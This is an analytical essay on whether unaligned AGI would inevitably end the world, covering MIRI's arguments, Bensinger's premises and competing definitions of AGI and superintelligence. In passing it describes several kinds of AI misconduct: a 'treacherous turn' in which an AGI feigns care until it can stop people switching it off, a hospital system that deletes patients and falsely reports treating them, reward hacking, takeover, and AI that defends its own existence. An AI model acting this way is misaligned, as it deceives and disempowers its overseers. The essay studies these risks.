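# Would an unaligned AGI inevitably end the world? How the answer depends on what AGI means

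## The claim that unaligned AGI ends the world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at roughly the human level or above, unlike a program that only plays chess. Since the 2000s, some researchers have argued that an AGI whose aims differ from those people intended would destroy humanity. People who reduce this claim to a slogan say the disaster is certain, while those who state it more carefully say it is the probable result of building AGI the way companies now build AI, or just a danger that nobody has ruled out. An objection that refutes one of these versions may not refute the others.

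### Models, training and alignment

An AI model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers. These numbers, the weights, determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the automated process that sets them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are junk. A training program compares each output with the right answer in a stock of data, nudges the weights so that the right answer becomes a little more probable, and does this billions of times over. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and no engineer can adjust them by hand to install a particular goal. (Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit whose staff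 are among the best-known defenders of the view that advanced AI would be fatal.)

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a person or an automatic test rates the result, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Companies use people's ratings this way to make chatbots helpful and polite.

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the chess program Stockfish as a simple example. If an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish computes another, and it chooses every move to win.

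A system is aligned if its aims match those that its developers, or people in general, intend it to have, and unaligned if they differ. The difference can be any size, so "unaligned" can describe both a system that aims to fill the planet with machinery and one with a slightly unwelcome preference about punctuation.

### Three strengths of the claim

The universal claim is that every possible unaligned AGI would end the world. The default claim is that an unaligned AGI built by foreseeable methods would very probably end the world. The weakest claim is only that some unaligned AGI could end the world.

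A single possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every unaligned AGI would end the world. Suppose a company wants an AGI that writes short reports, but training produces one that mildly prefers long ones and is about as able as a good office worker. It is unaligned because its aims differ from the intended ones, yet it is hard to see how it would end the world. A defender can reply that this isn't what anyone meant by "AGI" or "unaligned", but then the claim covers only a narrower class of systems, which the defender has to specify.

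The example does not weaken the default claim, because it gives no information about what training usually produces. Finding one edible mushroom in a wood disproves the claim that every mushroom there is deadly, but most of them still could be. To weaken the default claim, a critic needs evidence about the systems people are likely to build. To refute the claim that an unaligned AGI could possibly end the world, a critic would have to show that no unaligned AGI could ever destroy humanity, and few critics attempt this.

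Many people who worry about extinction from AI hold a view between "very probably" and "possibly". Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance at around 10 percent, and they argue that this alone would justify halting the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Someone can sign that statement without accepting the default claim, since even a modest probability of extinction is reason enough to work on reducing the risk.

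### From the "Scary Idea" to the 2025 book

In October 2010, the AGI developer Ben Goertzel nicknamed the claim the "Scary Idea" in an essay titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI, and had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for AI, later renamed MIRI. He was replying to commenters influenced by the institute, who had told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everybody. He defined the Scary Idea as the view that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design for a provably non-dangerous one, is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race, which makes extinction the default outcome but not an inevitable one.

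Goertzel had not found a clear argument for the idea in print, so he put one together from four things he kept hearing:

1. A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves itself over and over, and its intelligence grows too fast for people to intervene.
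4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything short of a provably friendly design will probably end with a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion follows if one grants all this. He found the first point reasonably plausible, though he thought that great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other minds. He found the rest less convincing. Human values have changed over history and already take many forms, which he saw as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had clearly shown the ability of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth point was, and he expected to learn this from experiments with early AGIs. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because the proof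 would depend on current physics, which changes, and on a mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody has.

Goertzel accepted the possibility claim, saying outright that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the default claim because he saw no argument for it. This seems a fair criticism of the literature in 2010, though part of what he criticized has since changed.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists reasons to expect AGI to end in catastrophe. Much of the list concerns training, and the argument does not depend on drawing minds at random. Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact objective does not make a system adopt that objective as its own aim and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. He says he isn't asking for proof of safety and would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out one decisive, world-protecting task with a less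 than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Goertzel's case against provable safety may well be right, but it does not address Yudkowsky's claim, which uses this lower standard.

A disagreement about experiments remains. Goertzel wanted to build early AGIs ("artificial toddlers", robot butlers, helpers for scientists), study how they behave, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Yudkowsky replies in effect that the results won't carry over. He thinks people can learn a great deal from weak systems, but that some failures appear only in a system that could actually defeat its makers, and that the first such failure would prevent any further experiments. He calls this the "first critical try". The strength of his argument depends on how smoothly AI ability grows. If dangerous systems closely resemble the slightly weaker ones before them, Goertzel's experiments could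 provide useful evidence about them.

Before giving the first numbered reason on his list, Yudkowsky says that safe AGI is possible in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that worked badly when there were many layers. The much better replacement was max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Simple answers can take a long time to find, and he thinks humanity lacks that time because he expects five more developers to have the power to destroy the world within about two years of the first.

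Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a narrower claim than its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as Lawfare quotes it, and based on anything remotely like present understanding. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares said yes, with the same two conditions. MIRI likewise expects that safe ways of building AI exist in principle, though it describes them as a long-term hope, and it puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't intervene.

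Given these conditions, a safe superintelligence trained by today's methods would refute the thesis. A safe design that relies on quite different technology would not contradict it, and a large advance in understanding would make it inapplicable without showing it was wrong. The thesis's main weakness is the word "remotely", since Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for how far a technique must depart from current ones before the prediction no longer applies.

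The thesis is also about superintelligence, so applying it to AGI requires assuming either that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence or that AGI is deadly by itself. MIRI's writers mostly rely on the first assumption. But according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a fictional scenario in the book suggests that even an AGI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, because it could copy itself at will, think faster and work without breaks.

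### Bensinger's premises

The written-out argument that Goertzel missed in 2010 arrived in 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical version with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, obliged on his own account and not on behalf of his colleagues at MIRI. He warned that people's real reasons are a pile of separate considerations and not a neat deduction. The argument concerns "STEM-level" AGI, meaning systems that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. In slightly compressed form it runs:

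1. As a strong default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
2. As a strong default, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. As a strong default, developers will soon scale them up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If there will very likely be no breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination before such systems arrive, then, given the first three premises, early ones will very likely kill all humans.
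5. There will very likely be no such breakthrough.

The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of when a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year. The argument is conditional, because the first two premises apply only "absent alignment breakthroughs" and the third also makes an exception for breakthroughs in coordination.

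Bensinger uses "want" to mean that the system's outputs competently steer the world towards certain states, whether or not it has feelings about them. He also treats the wish to kill as conditional, meaning that the system would remove humanity if it found an easy and reliable way to do so. His reason is that people could threaten nearly any project, and they also use (and consist of) resources that the project could use.

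Premise 4 looks like a formality, but it is where three strong defaults have to add up to "very likely". Let *N* be the absence of breakthroughs, *V* the system's not valuing human survival, *W* its wanting to kill everyone if it can, and *C* its being able to. If a system that wants to and can also does, then

P(ruin) ≥ P(*N*) × P(*V* | *N*) × P(*W* | *N*, *V*) × P(*C* | *N*, *V*, *W*).

If each factor is 90 percent, the product is about 66 percent. For the product to reach 90 percent, the factors have to average about 97 percent. The product is a lower bound on the probability of ruin because ruin could come by other routes, such as after a breakthrough that proved too small. Bensinger also points out that his fifth premise is stronger than he needs. He anticipated the objection and answers it by switching to explicit probabilities, or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough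 to make premise 4 true. The stipulation secures premise 4, but the argument then depends entirely on the first three premises.

### Five questions

Leaving aside deadlines and breakthroughs, the argument depends on five questions: whether the system pursues goals, whether those goals are bad for us, whether they lead it to seek power, whether it can succeed, and what happens to people if it does. A single possible unaligned AGI that is harmless because one of these answers is favourable is enough to refute the claim that every unaligned AGI would end the world. To rebut the weaker claim that unaligned AGI ends the world by default, a critic has to show that favourable answers are reasonably probable for the systems people will actually build.

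On the first question, Bensinger sets a low standard. The system only has to steer towards outcomes, in a way that a reflex does not. It needn't be conscious, have one goal, or keep the same goal over time. If an AGI could do advanced science without steering in this sense, his argument would fail at this step. The second question is his second premise, and it doesn't require that an AGI share all human values, only enough of them to leave people alive. The third is separate because a goal can be wrong and still require very little from the world. Bensinger thinks most goals require a lot. The fourth depends more than the others on what "AGI" means, since a system as able as one clever person and a system that outclasses all of humanity have very different odds.

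Bensinger's first premise is that the system wants to kill everyone, which already assumes an answer to the fifth question. But a takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power without people's agreement, need not cause extinction, since an AI could in principle hold all the power and leave people alive. Bensinger says his more important claim is that such an AGI would put nothing of significant value in our place, and that he wrote about survival because ordinary readers see at once why it matters.

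## Competing definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Whether an unaligned AGI could overpower people depends on how capable it is and whether it acts on its own, and people who use the term "AGI" disagree about both. The wording of a definition can also affect forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys whose median date for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047. The same surveys reach even odds on the full automation of labour only in 2116. It is hard to see why automating every job would take another 69 years if machines can already do every task better and more cheaply, so part of the gap probably comes from how the surveys worded the questions.

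### Work and rank

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Software that needs instructions at every step doesn't qualify, however clever it is, and neither does a system that only matches people. The definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, and it doesn't require any particular kind of mind. It also doesn't specify which occupations count, how much supervision is allowed, or at what cost the system must outperform people.

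An economic definition can count a machine as AGI because it is cheap enough to replace workers, even if it matches none of their mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, reviews nine earlier definitions and judges systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. It separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

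Performance runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5. Above the "Emerging" Level 1, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds as follows:

- Level 2, "Competent": the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.
- Level 3, "Expert": the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso": the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than every human.

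AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow "Virtuoso" system. Most earlier writers used "AGI" to mean roughly a Competent general system. Probably no living person would meet that standard, since a median lawyer is not also a median accountant, programmer and translator.

Morris and her colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and the system work together. A system could therefore reach a high level of performance and generality while people use it only as a tool. The scheme does not classify systems by their goals, if they have any. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split between narrow and general and propose five grades of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

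### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention humans at all. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) quotes it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

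Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, treated purely as something that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or any other task that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
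- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

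An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. One that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so doing well in the simpler environment counts roughly a thousand times as much. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments and no way to give them all an equal share. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they want to reward agents that use Occam's razor, trying simple explanations first.

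The formula applies equally to people, animals and machines, and in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) Legg and Hutter stress that it doesn't restrict how the agent works internally. But researchers can only approximate a real system's score, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require a general method for telling whether a program ever stops running, and no such method can exist.

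The weights also depend on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language in which program length is measured. Legg and Hutter think this does little harm, since switching to another language changes every K by at most some constant. But K is in the exponent, so adding 20 bits to it shrinks a weight by a factor of about a million. According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent score as optimal. Even with an uncontroversial machine, the measure gives very high weight to the simplest problems, which *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) considers a flaw.

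The formula has more basic gaps when used to argue about the end of the world. It scores agents but doesn't set a threshold for AGI. It also measures how well an agent collects rewards that somebody else has defined, and doesn't describe what the agent would aim for without those rewards.

### Ten abilities and the AGI score

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They pick ten broad abilities, weight each at 10 percent, and adapt human tests to machines. An AI that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI.

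They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth at most 10 points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
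| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
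| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, when Hendrycks and colleagues' 57 percent described a year-old system.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is tested with simple tasks such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or the name of a person met yesterday. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that a model's weights stay frozen after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the work it does. (Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.) Developers get around this by feeding the model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

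The definition excludes physical skills and specialized job knowledge, so even a full score wouldn't predict which jobs AI could take over. It also barely measures agency, since a system with no projects of its own could score 100. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, and a system gets it for solving a problem that someone else has set, such as planning a 14-day trip with awkward flight connections.

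Adding up the points can mislead as well, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. They describe an AI with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage as functionally impaired by amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that punishes weak spots. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 100, he computes the generalized mean

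M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average, in which a strength makes up for a weakness of the same size. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula needs a special case, it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores). Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58 percent, one point above the published figure.

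These lower totals are somewhat arbitrary too. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and his results depend on which number he picks. With one zero among ten abilities, picking a number a hundred times smaller would cut the geometric mean by more than a third. Still, his measure accounts for something an average misses, which is that skill at calculus doesn't help a system remember what its user told it last week.

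Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense, to mean that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The term describes correlations between abilities, not the number or strength of those abilities. Krakauer treated 19 language models as test subjects and five benchmarks as the tests. A single factor explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with a typical 40 to 60 percent for people. AI models therefore show general intelligence in the psychologists' sense, but a group of weak systems would too if those that did slightly better on one test also tended to do better on the others. The result doesn't show whether any of the models could run a company or outwit a government.

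Google DeepMind has moved closer to the psychologists' methods. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Morris, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties and compare systems with people on each. At the same time, the company launched a public competition to build the necessary tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

### Definitions made for arguments about danger

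Bensinger's definition of STEM-level AGI is narrower. It requires only the basic mental machinery to reason about the hard sciences as well as people do. A system could still qualify if it couldn't do physics because it had never studied it, as is true of many clever people. It doesn't have to be good company, manage a team or do most paid jobs. It also doesn't have to pursue goals, because Bensinger's argument treats that as a separate claim about what such systems will be like.

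The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report on the risk from power-seeking AI, avoids the term AGI and lists three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
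- *Strategic awareness*: its models represent with reasonable accuracy what it would gain by getting and keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith's definition requires much less breadth than Hendrycks's and much more agency. It would include a system that was a superb military strategist, made plans and understood the value of power, even if it couldn't tell a joke or fold a shirt, but it would exclude a system that was expert in many fields and had no objectives. The definition suits an argument about takeover because it includes the properties the argument needs, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to when AI will match human abilities in general.

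### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A Level 5 system on Morris's scale must outperform all humans, but not by the large margin that Bostrom requires. Bostrom's definition does not require the system to act by itself or have aims.

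People usually take "human" in these definitions to mean the best individual humans, which leaves out what humans can do together. No single person can design and build an airliner, but large organizations do it routinely. An AI could be more capable than any individual living scientist and still be weaker than all of them working together with access to factories, armies and courts.

Some people who worry about extinction have therefore started to use the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. They also wanted a separate name for what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, because people had begun to apply "superintelligence" to systems that are excellent at some kinds of programming but clumsy at other tasks. Part of the term's appeal is that it is awkward, so marketers are unlikely to adopt it.

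The new term may miss some AIs that could overwhelm people. Whether an AI can do that depends on people's defences as well as its intelligence, so an AI well short of this standard might beat a humanity that was unprepared or used only a fraction of its strength. "Takeover-capable" AI is a better term for discussing that possibility. An AI that already outclasses humanity should also be distinguished from one that could build such a system if it had enough computers. People might control the weaker AI by limiting its access to computers, but that may be hopeless against the stronger one.

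### Five properties compared

| Definition | Breadth | Level | Yardstick | Autonomy | Pursuit of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Human workers, job by job | Required | Not stated |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Individuals, task by task | Graded separately | Not required |
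| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | A score with no threshold | No human yardstick | The agent chooses its actions in every test | Measured by reward |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | One (very proficient) human | Not required | Not required |
| Bensinger's STEM-level AGI | All the hard sciences | Roughly human | One human | Not in the definition | Argued for separately |
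| Carlsmith's three properties | Some tasks that bring power | Above the best humans | The best individuals | Makes and carries out plans | Required |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Virtually all domains | Far above human | The best individuals | Not required | Not required |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Enough to outmatch humanity | Far above humanity | All of humanity | Not stated | Not stated |

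Autonomy and the pursuit of goals have separate columns because a system can have one without the other. An automatic warehouse might run for months without supervision and pursue no goal beyond the next delivery. Another system could have long-range objectives while its operators approve each step.

### Three test cases

A system that answers questions on any subject better than any expert, but does nothing unless asked, would satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It could also get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI if it could see, hear and remember. Morris would rate it at the top for performance and generality but low for autonomy. It wouldn't be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy, and it would lack the agentic planning on Carlsmith's list.

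Legg and Hutter's measure gives a less settled answer, because the score depends on how one connects the system to the test. If a simple program repeatedly sends the question-answerer the prompt "what should I do next?" and carries out each reply, the question-answerer becomes an agent with a very high score. A definition that excludes the system could therefore later include it without any change to the model.

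A million coordinated copies of an average office worker would not count as AGI on a strict reading of OpenAI's charter, because each copy matches a person without outperforming one. They aren't Competent in Morris's sense either, since the average worker is worse at law than the median lawyer and worse at programming than the median programmer. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably score them below 100 percent, because a full score requires mastery of all ten abilities. Bensinger's definition includes them most easily, because it requires basic mental machinery but not training.

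The assessment changes if the million copies count as one system, and most definitions don't specify whether they do, though OpenAI's does refer to "systems". Bostrom's book counts many lesser minds as a "collective superintelligence" if together they vastly outperform any existing thinking system. A million average workers might not qualify, since some companies already employ more people than that. They would also amount to only about one for every 8,000 humans, which is far from overwhelming superintelligence. But no company has a million employees who never sleep or quit and who all want the same thing. One has to judge how much that coordination adds, and testing a single copy won't help.

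The remaining example is a system that is superhuman at science but can't retain anything new. Suppose it earns full marks for the other nine abilities and nothing for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90 percent, so it would not be AGI by their definition. It would get a little under 40 percent on Fourati's measure. It may also fail OpenAI's test, because many jobs require people to remember what happened last week. Yet it is a STEM-level AGI if it can reason about all the hard sciences, and it has the advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. Whether it has the other two properties on his list depends on how it works, not on its score.

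A system like this could make discoveries that no human could make while failing a test that most schoolchildren pass. Good notes might also make up for its bad memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a contortion, which is fair when judging whether the system has a human range of abilities. But if the workaround is effective, it still adds to what the system can do to the world.

### Whether the word is still useful

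Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI". When researchers coined it in the early 2000s, it distinguished a distant hope from the programs of the day, each of which did one thing, such as filtering spam. She compares the concept to a cloud, which you can point at to show a direction when it is far away. AI systems are now inside the cloud, satisfying some definitions and falling well short of others, so the term no longer makes clear what people mean. She thinks this problem began as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but still well short of human level in most ways.

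Her argument depends on AI being jagged, meaning much better than people at some things and much worse at others. If ability had grown evenly, say from a preschool child's to a doctoral graduate's, systems would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between definitions wouldn't matter much. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories, which suggests she is right about the jaggedness. Some serious people have announced that AGI is here and others put it a decade or more away, though some of them may agree completely about what the systems can do.

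Toner recommends naming the milestone one has in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people for energy and chips. She objects less to "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough from present systems to point in a useful direction. She also grants that vagueness isn't always a fault, since love, justice and freedom are vague too.

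Aguilera Briones would keep the term AGI but require people to say which definition they are using before they announce that it has arrived. His framework, published in June 2026, grades a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, with no overall score: whether it is testable, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, names a clear standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. He adds a separate audit of who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

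OpenAI's charter partly meets all five criteria. *Levels of AGI* does well on breadth and on autonomy, which it addresses explicitly, and partly meets the other three. Hendrycks's definition does well on testing, breadth and comparison, but only partly meets the criteria for autonomy and stability.

He then applies the framework to a typical claim of his own wording: current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on performance over a chosen set of tasks can support the claim, and only if one accepts the choice of tasks. Hendrycks's definition doesn't support it, nor does that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. Under Morris's scheme, current AI is "Emerging", and under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence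 that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it compares AI with a well-educated adult but covers only some of what such an adult can do.

This assessment uses evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't settle what today's systems are. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the grading alone. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether a second grader would agree with him. His distinction between a yardstick and a pass mark is useful even without the grades.

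Vague words can still mark real thresholds. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but adults differ greatly from children, and governments manage to write laws about the difference. Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that people had a good reason for picking the human level, because AI with a narrower range of abilities than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive, as other technologies do. A system's owners need other people only as long as it has gaps that those people have to fill. The end of that need would be a momentous change, even if experts argued for years about when the last gap closed.

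This seems a good defence of having a threshold, but the threshold is for replacing people, and a system might become dangerous before or after reaching it. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could precede or follow AGI. One can engineer and produce a pathogen that causes a pandemic, another can attack power grids and financial systems, and a third can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. The third is close to Toner's AI that no longer needs people, and for someone worried about takeover it may be a better milestone than a score of 100 percent on ten abilities.

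How exact the definition has to be also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for public verdicts, such as whether a company has met a condition in a contract, where two hostile lawyers should be able to reach the same answer. He notes that a definition meant to trigger protective measures would need different priorities. It should trigger them early, even if that causes a few false alarms.

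## What counts as unaligned, and whether intelligence would correct bad goals

Suppose a hospital asks a capable AI system to shorten its waiting list for operations. The system could go wrong in at least five ways:

- It misreads the instruction. It thinks the hospital wants fewer names on the list, so it deletes some. When somebody explains, it puts them back.
- It has slightly wrong values. It understands the request and cares about the patients, but it gives a little too much weight to speed and too little to comfort.
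- It is indifferent to people. It cares about the length of the list and nothing else, and it treats the staff's objections as an obstacle.
- It deceives the people in charge. It deletes names and reports that it has treated the patients.
- It is hostile. It wants the patients to suffer.

Better understanding helps only when a system has misread what people want. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat or hug his family. Midas left out things he cared about so deeply that he never thought to mention them. A cleverer wish-granter could have worked out what he meant, but its goals would determine whether it acted on his meaning or his words. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions video-game systems that learned to collect points by going round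 in circles forever. Explaining the purpose of the game to such a system wouldn't help, because its training rewarded points.

Deception is a behaviour, so it can accompany nearly any set of values, and it makes the other faults harder to find. In a "treacherous turn", an AGI pretends to care about humanity until it is strong enough to stop people switching it off. The arguments for extinction don't depend on the hostility that films usually show. Bensinger's, for example, depends only on indifference.

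Slightly wrong values are the hardest to assess. They cause some discomfort in a system that schedules operations at one hospital, but could do much more harm in one that runs the world for a thousand years, depending on whether that system pushes its preferences to extremes.

### Aligned with whom?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system "intent-aligned" if it is trying to do what its operators want. This definition leaves out what everyone else wants. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola, and to help release it. A system that obeyed would be aligned with its operator but catastrophic for humanity. Refusing would make it much safer for everyone else, even though it would then be unaligned with its operator.

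If "unaligned" means "not aligned with the operator's intent", an AGI that follows every order except orders to help with murder is unaligned, so the claim that every unaligned AGI would end the world is false. People who warn about unaligned AGI usually mean a system whose aims conflict with human survival. But alignment with humanity in general is harder to define. Heylighen points out that even "avoid harm" is disputed, because people disagree about whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harm.

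People are also unaligned with one another. Employees rarely share all their employer's aims, and most people are fairly indifferent to most strangers. Some are hostile to everyone. Leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. By Nielsen's account, they killed dozens of people, but they failed to end the world.

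This is a good reason to doubt that one unaligned AGI with roughly human ability would end the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that a much stronger system would. People with different aims live together partly because they need each other and no individual can overpower the rest. The record is worse where power was very unequal. Nielsen notes that colonial powers destroyed or oppressed indigenous populations, often out of indifference rather than malice.

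### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the usual argument against expecting a sufficiently intelligent system to notice that its goals were bad and drop them. The thesis, which Bostrom (2012) puts forward with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

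In its weak form, the thesis is only that such minds are possible. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defends a version of this by arguing that, in principle, it is almost never much harder to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means to something else. Someone might learn carpentry because she needs a table or because she enjoys it. Similarly, a superintelligence could presumably make paperclips very well if somebody paid it enough. If so, the necessary planning ability can exist, and it is hard to see why a mind that simply liked paperclips couldn't have it too.

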